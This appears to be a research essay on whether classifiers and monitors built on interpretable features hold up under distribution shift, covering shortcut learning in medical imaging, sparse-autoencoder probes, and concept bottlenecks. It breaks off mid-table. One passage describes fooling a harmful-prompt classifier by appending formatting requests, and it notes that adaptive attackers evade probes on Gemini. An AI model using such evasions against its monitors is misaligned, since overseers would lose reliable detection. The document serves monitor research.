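# Do monitors built on semantically meaningful features survive distribution shift better?

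## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

A monitor is a classifier that scores inputs, outputs or a model's internal state for a property of concern. In radiology, a monitor may score a chest X-ray for pneumonia. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, studied such classifiers for chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. In media forensics, a monitor scores a photograph for signs that it came from a generator, meaning a model that produces synthetic images, video, audio or text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a monitor at Google DeepMind that flags prompts asking Gemini, a language model, for help with cyberattacks.

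A monitor learns from labelled examples and then has to work on data that differ from them, a difference called distribution shift. Monitors often do worse on these out-of-distribution data than on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data. One common explanation is the features they use. A feature is any measurable property of the data, or of a network's internal state, that a monitor can use. Sam Marks, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) at Anthropic, gives an example in *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. Suppose every X-ray with pneumonia comes from hospital A and every X-ray without it comes from hospital B. A classifier trained on these X-rays learns to tell the two hospitals apart. The look of hospital A's images is an incidental artifact, meaning that it goes with the label only because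 of how the data were collected. An artifact that a trained classifier relies on is called a shortcut.

The natural remedy is to build monitors on semantically meaningful features, meaning features that a person can name and would accept as a reason for the monitor's verdict. Many people expect such monitors to survive distribution shift better. This expectation is plausible, but it combines several ideas, and in practice some can be true without the others.

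### What a monitor reads and what it returns

While a neural network processes an input it computes long lists of internal numbers, its activations. A language model produces one such list, of length d, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe has a vector w of d weights and averages over the n tokens of the prompt:

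f = (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation vector of token j. The monitor adds a constant b, maps the result to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function σ, and raises an alarm if σ(f + b) exceeds a threshold τ. A probe that may use every dimension is called dense. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model already computes the activations, whereas running a second language model of similar size could double the computation for each request. But a dense probe is a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a person can't tell from the direction alone what it stands for.

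Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to supply the missing description. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero; this list is the sparse code, and each position in it is a latent. The decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction per active latent:

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ),  x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² and the activity of the latents, and it needs no labels. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a latent fires and writes a description of it. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent that fires on mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens. A probe on a handful of such latents is one candidate for a monitor built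 on meaningful features. Another, more common in medicine, is the concept bottleneck, a classifier that first scores named concepts, such as the margin of a breast mass, and then decides from those scores alone.

The usual summary of a monitor's quality is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, but a working monitor needs one, called its operating point, which is usually set for a fixed false positive rate. If distribution shift raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the monitor may produce many more false alarms at that threshold.

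### How the data can change

The joint distribution of an input x and its label y factors as p(x)·p(y|x) or as p(y)·p(x|y), and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out the standard classification of distribution shifts by which factor changes. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Under prior probability shift, called prevalence shift in medicine, the label becomes more or less frequent while p(x|y) stays fixed. Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input tends to get a different label. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of health centres that grade the same kind of image on different scales.

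Prevalence can differ enormously between datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. Any false positive rate or AUROC from the iCAD set therefore depends on just two benign cases. The right correction also depends on the kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues note that recalibrating a classifier's outputs often corrects for a prevalence shift but can do serious damage if the images themselves have changed. Changes in the images are also hard to detect reliably from the classifier's outputs alone. On 250 mammography exams, a test that compared only output scores detected 25% of scanner shifts, while tests on features from trained image encoders detected at least 80%.

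For the present question the change that counts most is one in the relation between a single feature and the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) states it formally. Split the input into core features xᶜ and spurious features xˢ such that

p_train(xᶜ|y) = p_test(xᶜ|y)  and  p_train(xˢ|y) ≠ p_test(xˢ|y).

The hospital's look in Marks's example belongs to xˢ, because a third hospital will have both sick and healthy patients.

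Practitioners also sort shifts by cause. A new generator may leave none of the traces that a forensic monitor learned to detect from earlier generators. A new version of the monitored model changes what the activations mean, so an old weight vector w may no longer be useful. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the model and its data change together, as when someone develops a monitor on an accessible model and then applies it to another model on private data. An adversary can also cause a shift by changing the inputs in response to the monitor, which makes the new data depend on the features the monitor uses. Kramár and colleagues considerably improved their probes on long prompts but did not significantly lower the success rate of adaptive attackers.

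### Five senses of "meaningful"

In the everyday sense, a feature is meaningful if a person can name it. Whether they can depends on people and their vocabulary, so a meaningful feature may not be a good basis for any conclusion.

A feature can also be meaningful because it causes the target. This sense is awkward in medicine. Castro and colleagues point out that a melanoma confirmed by biopsy causes the look of the skin lesion. Their test is whether editing the image would have changed the label. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, though it could change a label that a dermatologist assigned by eye. So the visual signs that doctors trust most are often effects of the disease, and a strict demand for causes would exclude them. Castro and colleagues also describe a predictor that is neither cause nor effect. Sunlight raises vitamin D and damages skin cells, so vitamin D levels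 predict the damage, but on this model taking supplements would not affect it.

When the monitored system is itself a network, "causal" can also mean that the feature influences the model's output. A probe may read information that is present in the activations but plays no part in the behaviour. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compares monitors that had the activations from the run that produced a behaviour with monitors that had only activations from other runs of the same model, matched on visible properties of the transcript. Monitors without the original activations kept most of the performance, though having the originals gave a modest and consistent gain. Much of what these monitors detect is therefore not specific to the computation that led to the behaviour.

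A feature is stable if its relation to the label stays the same across the domains considered. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) warns that shared equipment, backgrounds or preprocessing can make an artifact stable across every domain in a study even though it contributes little or nothing to the target. Such an artifact may stop predicting the label at a new site.

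The remaining sense is robustness in the narrow sense, meaning that small changes to the input do not disturb the feature. This also does not guarantee stability. According to *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), earlier work had found that training against tiny, deliberately chosen perturbations can make a classifier worse under distribution shift. The paper's own results include exceptions when the perturbations are smaller.

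One latent from the work of Bricken and colleagues has some of these properties and lacks others. They trained classifiers to recognize prompts about biological weapons, and found that a latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions for academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. This feature is easy to name, and it was fairly stable, since it was associated mostly with harmless prompts in three of the synthetic datasets. But formatting instructions don't make a prompt harmless, so they are not a good reason for the verdict. The association is also easy to break. When the team appended a formatting request to harmful prompts, the classifiers scored almost all of them as harmless. It is less clear whether the language model itself uses the latent in this way. The team found it natural that the model might associate academic style with innocent requests,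 but this is a conjecture.

### The argument for the claim

The case for monitors built on meaningful features rests on four premises.

1. Meaningful features keep their relation to the label when the data change.
2. Artifacts do not.
3. A monitor limited to meaningful features therefore loses less than one that uses artifacts.
4. People can find the meaningful features and measure them in new data.

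The "therefore" is sound if "keep their relation" has the formal sense given above. Suppose p(xᶜ|y) is the same before and after the shift, and the monitor's score depends only on xᶜ. Then the distribution of scores stays the same for positive cases and for negative cases, so the true and false positive rates at any threshold and the AUROC also stay the same. Accuracy may still change with the prevalence of the label.

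Real features may not meet the condition. Castro and colleagues describe manifestation shift, in which a disease takes a different anatomical form in a new population. A lesion is then still an excellent reason for a diagnosis, but its relation to the label has changed. Artifacts, meanwhile, may persist. If every site runs its images through the same software, a monitor that relies on a trace of that software is unaffected by the move to a new site. A monitor also receives only an image of the lesion, so a new scanner can spoil the measurement of a feature even if the feature's relation to the disease is intact.

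More generally, finding the right features is hard because a learner with no data from the new domain has to assume that something stays the same, and different methods assume different things (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training, carefully tuned, did as well as the methods designed to carry over to new domains, several of which look for invariant features. This suggests that comparing a few training domains is a poor way to find invariant features, though such features may still exist.

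A sharper version of the claim came out of an exchange in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had reasoned that a probe can learn noise, spurious correlations and the true signal from its training set. With enough data, a probe stops fitting the noise, and they expected a probe on a few readable latents to favour the true signal over the spurious correlations. Their own experiment on harmful prompts did not support this. Marks replied that the underlying hypothesis was that classifiers generalize better when they depend only on "a small set of concepts in a reasonable ontology" (an ontology is a scheme for dividing the world into concepts). In his view, this hypothesis was not really about SAEs, or even about neural networks. He thought it might have been true, but he considered the conceptual arguments for it "somewhat weak".

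The doubt seems justified, because an SAE may represent a spurious pattern just as well as a genuine one, as Smith and colleagues later conceded. Limiting a probe to a few latents therefore gives no reason to expect it to use the genuine ones. Marks thought a fair test would have a person who understands the latents decide which ones the probe may use. In *principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he thinks interpretability is unlikely to produce a better classifier when the training data resemble the data in use, but that it might when a spurious cue runs through all the data anyone can obtain.

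### Two yardsticks

"Survives better" can mean that a monitor scores higher after the shift, or that it has a smaller shift gap, which is the change in its score from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two classifiers that rank differently on these measures. One falls from 80% accuracy to 75%, and the other from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new data despite its much larger gap. A monitor can even have no gap because it guesses at random both before and after the shift.

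Taori and colleagues therefore measure two quantities. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy expected of ordinary models that scored the same before the shift. Relative robustness is a modified model's accuracy after the shift minus the original model's. Image classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes show why both are needed. On a test of neighbouring video frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but their relative robustness, for models of the ResNet-50 design, averaged −8.5 points. Their accuracy before the shift was so much lower than the original models' that they still scored worse after it, despite losing less.

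Something similar can happen when people choose the features for their meaning. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) reports experiments on text classifiers, including sentiment classifiers, in which noise replaced the words that human annotators had not marked as reasons for the label. In one comparison, accuracy fell by about 10% inside the domain and rose by 1.5% outside it, which favours the meaningful words whether we measure accuracy outside the domain or the gap between the two accuracies. In another, accuracy fell by 6.2% inside the domain and by 2.3 to 5.5% outside it, so the gap shrank even though the classifier did worse in both settings.

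Scores from before the shift cannot replace either measurement. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found across many datasets that accuracy after a shift rises with accuracy before it, along a nearly straight line. That pattern would put any monitor that sacrifices accuracy for meaning at a disadvantage after the shift. But they also found exceptions, including classifiers of tumour tissue. Among those that reached 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that the classifiers that are most accurate before the shift become the least accurate after it.

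Good evidence for the claim would come from comparing monitors that are trained on the same data, are tested on the same data from before and after the shift, and differ only in the features they can use. If the monitor built on meaningful features has a smaller drop in score, that would support the idea that those features keep their relation to the label. A hospital or an AI company would have a reason to switch to that monitor only if it also scored higher on the new data, at the threshold they actually use.

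## Incidental artifacts: how medical image classifiers learned the wrong thing

Some of the best-known support for the argument's second premise, that artifacts lose their relation to the label when the data change, comes from medicine. From 2018 on, several teams found that image classifiers with excellent test scores relied partly on hospital equipment, ink or traces of treatment. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped such failures under the term "shortcut learning", in which a network learns a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere.

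Their toy example is a network that tells stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judge by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or by position. A person would judge by shape, but nothing in the training data favours that rule. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the team moved the shapes.

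### Why training favours a shortcut

Training changes a network's weights to reduce its errors on the labelled examples, so the network can learn to rely on any feature that reduces those errors. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual loss function, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has one simple predictor. Developers then test the network on images held back from the same collection. These images contain the same artifact, so a network that relies on it still scores well. A larger collection rarely helps, because it usually has the same biases.

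None of this explains why a network would prefer a shortcut to a feature that predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They built artificial inputs of the form

x = αₛ·wₛ·zₛ + α_c·w_c·z_c

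Here zₛ is the shortcut, z_c is the core feature, wₛ and w_c are random directions, and each α sets how strongly its feature appears in the input. In one setting, the core feature predicted the right label for 90% of examples and the shortcut for 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, while linear models showed little of this bias. Size had a similar effect in pictures. A standard image network relied more on the colour of a large circle than on that of a small square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. A bright metal marker on an X-ray is presumably far more available than a faint patch in the lung.

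### Hospitals, markers and ink

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

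Much of the 0.931 was available without looking at anyone's lungs. Suppose a classifier simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If a is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, b is the share of other images that come from NIH, and ties count as half, then

AUROC = (a + b)/2

In the full collection a is about 0.91 and b about 0.80, which gives roughly 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured on their test set. A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

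The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly reflects an inflated score on data from the training hospitals, rather than a failure in Indiana. The same network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. In Indiana it scored higher than networks trained only on NIH (0.725) or only on Mount Sinai (0.756), though Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap widely. An Indiana hospital that chose its monitor by the smallest drop in score under shift might therefore have chosen badly.

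Another experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence that the shortcut does harm. They built training sets of equal size, each with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the cases were divided equally, the AUROC was 0.739 on test images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, it was 0.899 on the hospitals' own images and 0.641 on Indiana's. The drop in Indiana is uncertain because there were few cases there, but the gap between the two scores clearly grew.

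Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often trained on data with an even stronger artifact. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) followed a common practice by combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from NIH. Every systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. They also assembled a second dataset from a single region of Spain, where they expected fewer shortcuts. Models trained on either dataset had AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from that dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other.

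The gap remained when the team counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This check mattered because X-rays in publications tend to show obvious disease, while a patient with a positive laboratory test may have normal-looking lungs. X-rays also carry a small marker for the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the collections. When the team swapped the markers in one pair of images, the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one half. Only about 4 in 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

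Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma classifier that had European approval as a medical device. They photographed the same 130 skin lesions with and without violet surgical ink. The classifier mistook 17 of the 107 harmless moles for melanoma without ink and 58 with it. When the team cropped the ink out, it mistook only 3. The AUROC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised scores generally, which mainly affected results at the fixed threshold. The team suggests that ink may have been more common in the training images of melanomas. Cropping must also have changed something besides the ink, because the classifier did better on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones.

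### The chest drain

No doctor would cite a metal token or a patch of ink as the reason for a diagnosis, but it is less clear whether a chest drain is an incidental artifact. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On an X-ray, the tube is often more obvious than the collapse.

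*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH images and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. After the radiologist labelled the drains in the test set, the AUROC could be calculated separately for cases with a drain (0.94) and without one (0.77). It was 0.87 overall. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on cases that doctors had already treated, which are usually harmless, rather than on untreated ones, which can be fatal.

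The drain is a meaningful feature by most everyday standards. People can name it, and a radiologist who sees one has good reason to believe that the patient has or recently had a pneumothorax. Both the drain and the visible collapse of the lung are effects of the disease, but the drain appears only after someone has made a diagnosis. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the NIH test images had a drain, so a monitor that only detected drains would find those cases but almost none of the new, undiagnosed cases in an emergency department. It might still be useful for counting past cases in an archive, so whether a drain is an acceptable reason for the verdict depends on what the monitor is for.

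A nameable feature can therefore be a shortcut, and asking developers to use only medically relevant features might not exclude it. A concept bottleneck model with "chest drain" among its concepts could also rely on the drain as a shortcut.

The drain's association with the disease also carries over between hospitals. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks on CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford, and tested them on images from CheXpert and NIH. None of the images without pneumothorax contained a drain. On CheXpert, the AUROC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax case had a drain, 0.81 when half did, and 0.77 when none did. On the NIH images, it was 0.81 when every case had a drain and 0.66 when none did. A developer who compared the CheXpert score for the half-drained cases with the NIH score for treated patients would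 thus have found no drop, even though the networks performed poorly on untreated patients. Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a classifier relying on common medical practice might generalize well and still be of little clinical use.

### Detecting a shortcut, and what the tests miss

An external test, on data from a hospital that supplied no training images, reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If either is correlated with the diagnosis at both the training and new hospitals, some of the external AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76 also comes from shortcuts. A drop in score does not prove that the network used a shortcut, because the new hospital may have harder cases or label them by different rules.

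Subgroup tests can find a shortcut that still works after the move, as they did for drains, but someone first has to suspect the subgroup and label it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the metadata developers have available. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find subgroups automatically by clustering images according to the network's internal features. This worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error one. On X-rays of limbs, the clusters barely separated images with metal implants from the rest. A difference in performance between subgroups can also have causes other than a shortcut. In the same paper, a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see.

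Inserting or removing an artifact is the most direct test of whether a classifier uses it, because the patient stays the same. But researchers can only edit artifacts they have thought of. They often look for candidates with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to a prediction. A map that highlights the lung is only weak reassurance, because it does not show which property of the lung the classifier used. Edits can also have side effects, as the cropped skin images showed, which is why DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swaps with random patches.

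Developers can also test a dataset for shortcuts before training a monitor on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", classifiers that respond to a single image property, such as contrast or sharpness. If one of them can tell sick patients from healthy ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. These tests found both contrast and sharpness shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection made by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A negative result covers only those two properties. A positive result shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a particular monitor relies on it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes a broader set of automatic checks that select suspicious images for a person to review.

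### Do pretrained medical models still carry these cues?

Many newer classifiers start from an encoder already trained on large collections of medical images and text. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied one called MedCLIP. They kept its image encoder fixed and trained 17 linear probes on successive layers to detect disease. On the NIH images, the last probe's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 in the subgroup with drains and 0.812 in the subgroup without.

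This gap is much smaller than the earlier ones, but the tests are not comparable. In the CheXpert experiment, only patients with pneumothorax had drains, so a drain alone could separate them from the others. In the MedCLIP study, the drain subgroup also contained 10,494 images without pneumothorax. Drains could not separate the two groups within that subgroup, so a probe that relied heavily on them could still show a small gap. The drain labels were also unreliable, because software had produced them for the images without pneumothorax. When the team inspected five of these images, three labeled "no drain" contained one.

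Pedersen and colleagues also provide evidence from the layers at which the probes become confident. For pneumothorax, confidence rose late in the network, where small local marks had their effect in earlier experiments with artificial artifacts. But it also rose late for pneumothorax patients without drains, and a genuine local sign of disease might produce the same curve. A study by Sourget and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, provides somewhat stronger evidence. In that study, six medical models of this type all did better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

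It is less clear whether these encoders also register the scanner. The team compared two manufacturers' machines in PadChest, a Spanish collection. For enlarged hearts, the AUROCs were 0.917 and 0.893, and the probes showed no pattern that suggested a shortcut. For pneumothorax, confidence rose early, which scanner noise might cause, but one manufacturer's test images included only four positive cases and also had a letter "R" in the corner. The probes were trained to detect disease, so they could not directly measure how much the encoder represents about the scanner. The mammography tests by Roschewitz and colleagues are more informative. They detected scanner shifts from the features of trained encoders, so those features must carry some trace of the scanner, though a monitor built on such an encoder might not use it.

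### Removing a shortcut without naming a feature

The cases from Zech and DeGrave support the premise that artifacts stop predicting the label at a new hospital. The drain is a partial exception, since it still predicts the label there but fails when the patients are untreated. None of these studies included a second monitor trained on named signs of disease in the same images, so they do not show that meaningful features would have done better.

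Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, compared two ways of training on the same biased data. They trained networks to recognize heart failure from X-rays in which the diagnosis was correlated with being over 63, then tested them on images without that correlation. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.66. For the second method, they first trained a network to recognize pneumonia on data without the age bias, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on the biased heart-failure images. This gave 0.84, although the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

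The team hoped the second method would encourage reliance on the signs clinicians use, but nobody had to name or choose those signs. The gain came from learning features on data in which age was a poor guide to the answer. Better training data alone may therefore prevent much of the harm from shortcuts, and a monitor built on named features would need to beat a monitor trained on such data, not just one that learned the shortcut.

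## Features named by experts: do they carry over to new hospitals?

Several teams have tested the claim in medicine by making a classifier use the features a clinician would use, then evaluating it on images from elsewhere. Some have the classifier score clinical signs before it makes a diagnosis. Others mark the location of the disease in the training images. Both approaches need more human labels than ordinary training, so when they help, it is hard to tell whether the improvement comes from the meaning of the features or from the extra labels.

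### From image to concepts to verdict

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn any neural network into a concept bottleneck. The idea was older, but ordinary networks had overtaken the first versions, from around 2009, in accuracy. The classifier has two parts:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

For a knee X-ray x, g scores ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f predicts the severity of arthritis from those ten scores alone. If f is linear, its output is Σₖ wₖĉₖ + b, where ĉₖ is the score for sign k and wₖĉₖ is that sign's contribution to the prediction. A radiologist who sees that g has mistaken an artifact for a bone spur can correct that score, and f then predicts the severity again from the corrected scores. Developers can train g and f separately or together. Joint training minimizes the error in the predicted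 severity plus λ times the error in the sign scores, so when λ is small, training can make the sign scores less accurate to improve the severity prediction.

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck network was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network. Its typical error was 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for the ordinary network. But a network that learned to predict the same ten signs as a side task, without having to base its severity score on them, had an error of 0.425, so the extra labels may explain most of the improvement.

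Koh and colleagues tested a shift in background using photographs of 200 bird species. They pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds and the jointly trained bottleneck 48.2%. The team's explanation is that many species share a concept such as black wings, so the network sees it against many backgrounds and has less reason to associate it with any of them. This would help only if the concepts are less closely tied to the background than the label is, and the team did not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. They did not report results for the network with the side task on this test.

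### Concept leakage

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose that g tends to give a knee with bone spurs a score of 0.62 if the image comes from hospital A and 0.58 if it comes from hospital B. Both scores mean "bone spurs", but f can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart, and the shortcut is back under a clinical name. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

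I(Ĉₖ; Y) > I(Cₖ; Y)

Here Cₖ is the true value of concept k, Ĉₖ is the network's representation of it, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Leakage can be so severe that a classifier does well with concepts that are uninformative or even empty, as *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gave bottlenecks random, meaningless concepts for sorting photographs into ten classes. The paper's own design, which limits leakage, still reached 75% accuracy, and an ordinary bottleneck did better. Even accurate concepts can leak, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025).

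One test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images. A classifier that depends on what the concepts mean should then do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and one other, and found no leakage in its own model but strong leakage in a "label-free" bottleneck, which gets its concepts from a pretrained vision-language model instead of human labels. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove small differences like the one between 0.62 and 0.58, but would also discard the network's uncertainty.

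Some newer designs let extra information bypass the concepts, because a list of concepts is rarely complete. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that this can make correcting the concepts less effective under distribution shift. They added noise to images and then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. A plain bottleneck became as accurate as it was on clean images with the same corrections, but a model with a bypass remained significantly worse because the noise had also corrupted the extra information.

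### Concepts from medical texts

*A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) contains the most thorough medical test of the claim. It introduces KnoBo (short for "Knowledge-enhanced Bottlenecks"), which works in four steps.

1. A search retrieves passages about each disease from 5.5 million articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. The language model GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions that someone could answer from the image, such as whether there is ground-glass opacity (a hazy patch in the lung). The team kept 150 questions for each type of image.
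2. For each question, a smaller language model reads 2,000 reports that accompany other images and records whether each report implies a yes. For chest X-rays the reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. No comparable reports exist for skin images, so GPT-4V wrote captions for them.
3. A simple classifier for each question learns to predict the answer from the output of an image encoder.
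4. A linear layer maps the 150 answers to a diagnosis. During training, a penalty pulls each weight towards the sign that a language model considers medically plausible.

The team built ten datasets with deliberate artifacts, five of chest X-rays and five of skin lesions. In each one, all the training images of one class came from one group, and all those of the other class came from another. The groups differed in sex, age, race or skin colour, the patient's position or the site of the lesion, or the source of the images. The team reversed the pairing in the test images. Ten other datasets had ordinary random splits and no added artifact. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

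| Classifier | X-ray, artifact as in training | X-ray, artifact reversed | X-ray, none added | Skin, artifact as in training | Skin, artifact reversed | Skin, none added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully retrained network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear probe | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Probe, encoder trained on concept labels | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
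| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 78.1 |

(For KnoBo on the reversed skin images, Yang and colleagues report an average of 70.5, but the five scores they list average 71.9.)

KnoBo was far more accurate than the ordinary classifiers after the reversal and had a much smaller shift gap. Without an added artifact, it was 0.7 points less accurate than the linear probe on X-rays and 6.2 points less accurate than the fully retrained network on skin images. The team attributes the larger deficit on skin images to the machine-written captions.

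The reversal is a much harsher test than a move to a new hospital, where the artifact would usually become uninformative instead of pointing to the wrong answer. The test sets have two equally common classes, so random guessing would score 50%, well above both ordinary classifiers on X-rays. KnoBo scored only 38.8% when the artifact was the patient's age and 45.3% when it was the patient's position. It was evidently still using those artifacts, perhaps because some genuine signs, such as an enlarged heart, are more common in older people. When the artifact was where the image came from, KnoBo did best on skin images from Barcelona and Vienna, scoring 77.5% after the reversal compared with 27.1% for the linear probe, but both cities had supplied training images, so neither was new to the model.

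Giving GPT-4 medical literature seems to have helped little. When it wrote the questions without documents, average accuracy on the datasets with artifacts was 72.9% for X-rays and 78.4% for skin images, compared with 74.3% and 78.3% when it used PubMed. Accuracy was slightly lower with textbooks than with no documents.

### Showing a classifier where the disease is

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, tested two networks on collections that supplied no training images. Radiologists labelled 34,501 chest X-rays from one institution for nine diseases and drew a box around each lesion. CheXNet learned only from the yes-or-no labels for whole images, while CheXDet also learned from the boxes. CheXDet proposes suspicious regions, scores each one, and uses the highest score for a disease as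 its score for the whole image.

On new images from the same institution, the two networks did not differ significantly on any of the nine diseases when trained on at least 40% of the training data. With 20%, CheXNet was better on pneumonia, tuberculosis and fractures, and CheXDet was better on pneumothorax and aortic calcification. The AUROCs on images from other institutions follow, with CheXNet's first in each pair.

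| Disease | NIH images | PadChest images |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 → 0.67 | 0.55 → 0.78 |
| Nodule | 0.68 → 0.80 (nodule or mass) | 0.66 → 0.78 |
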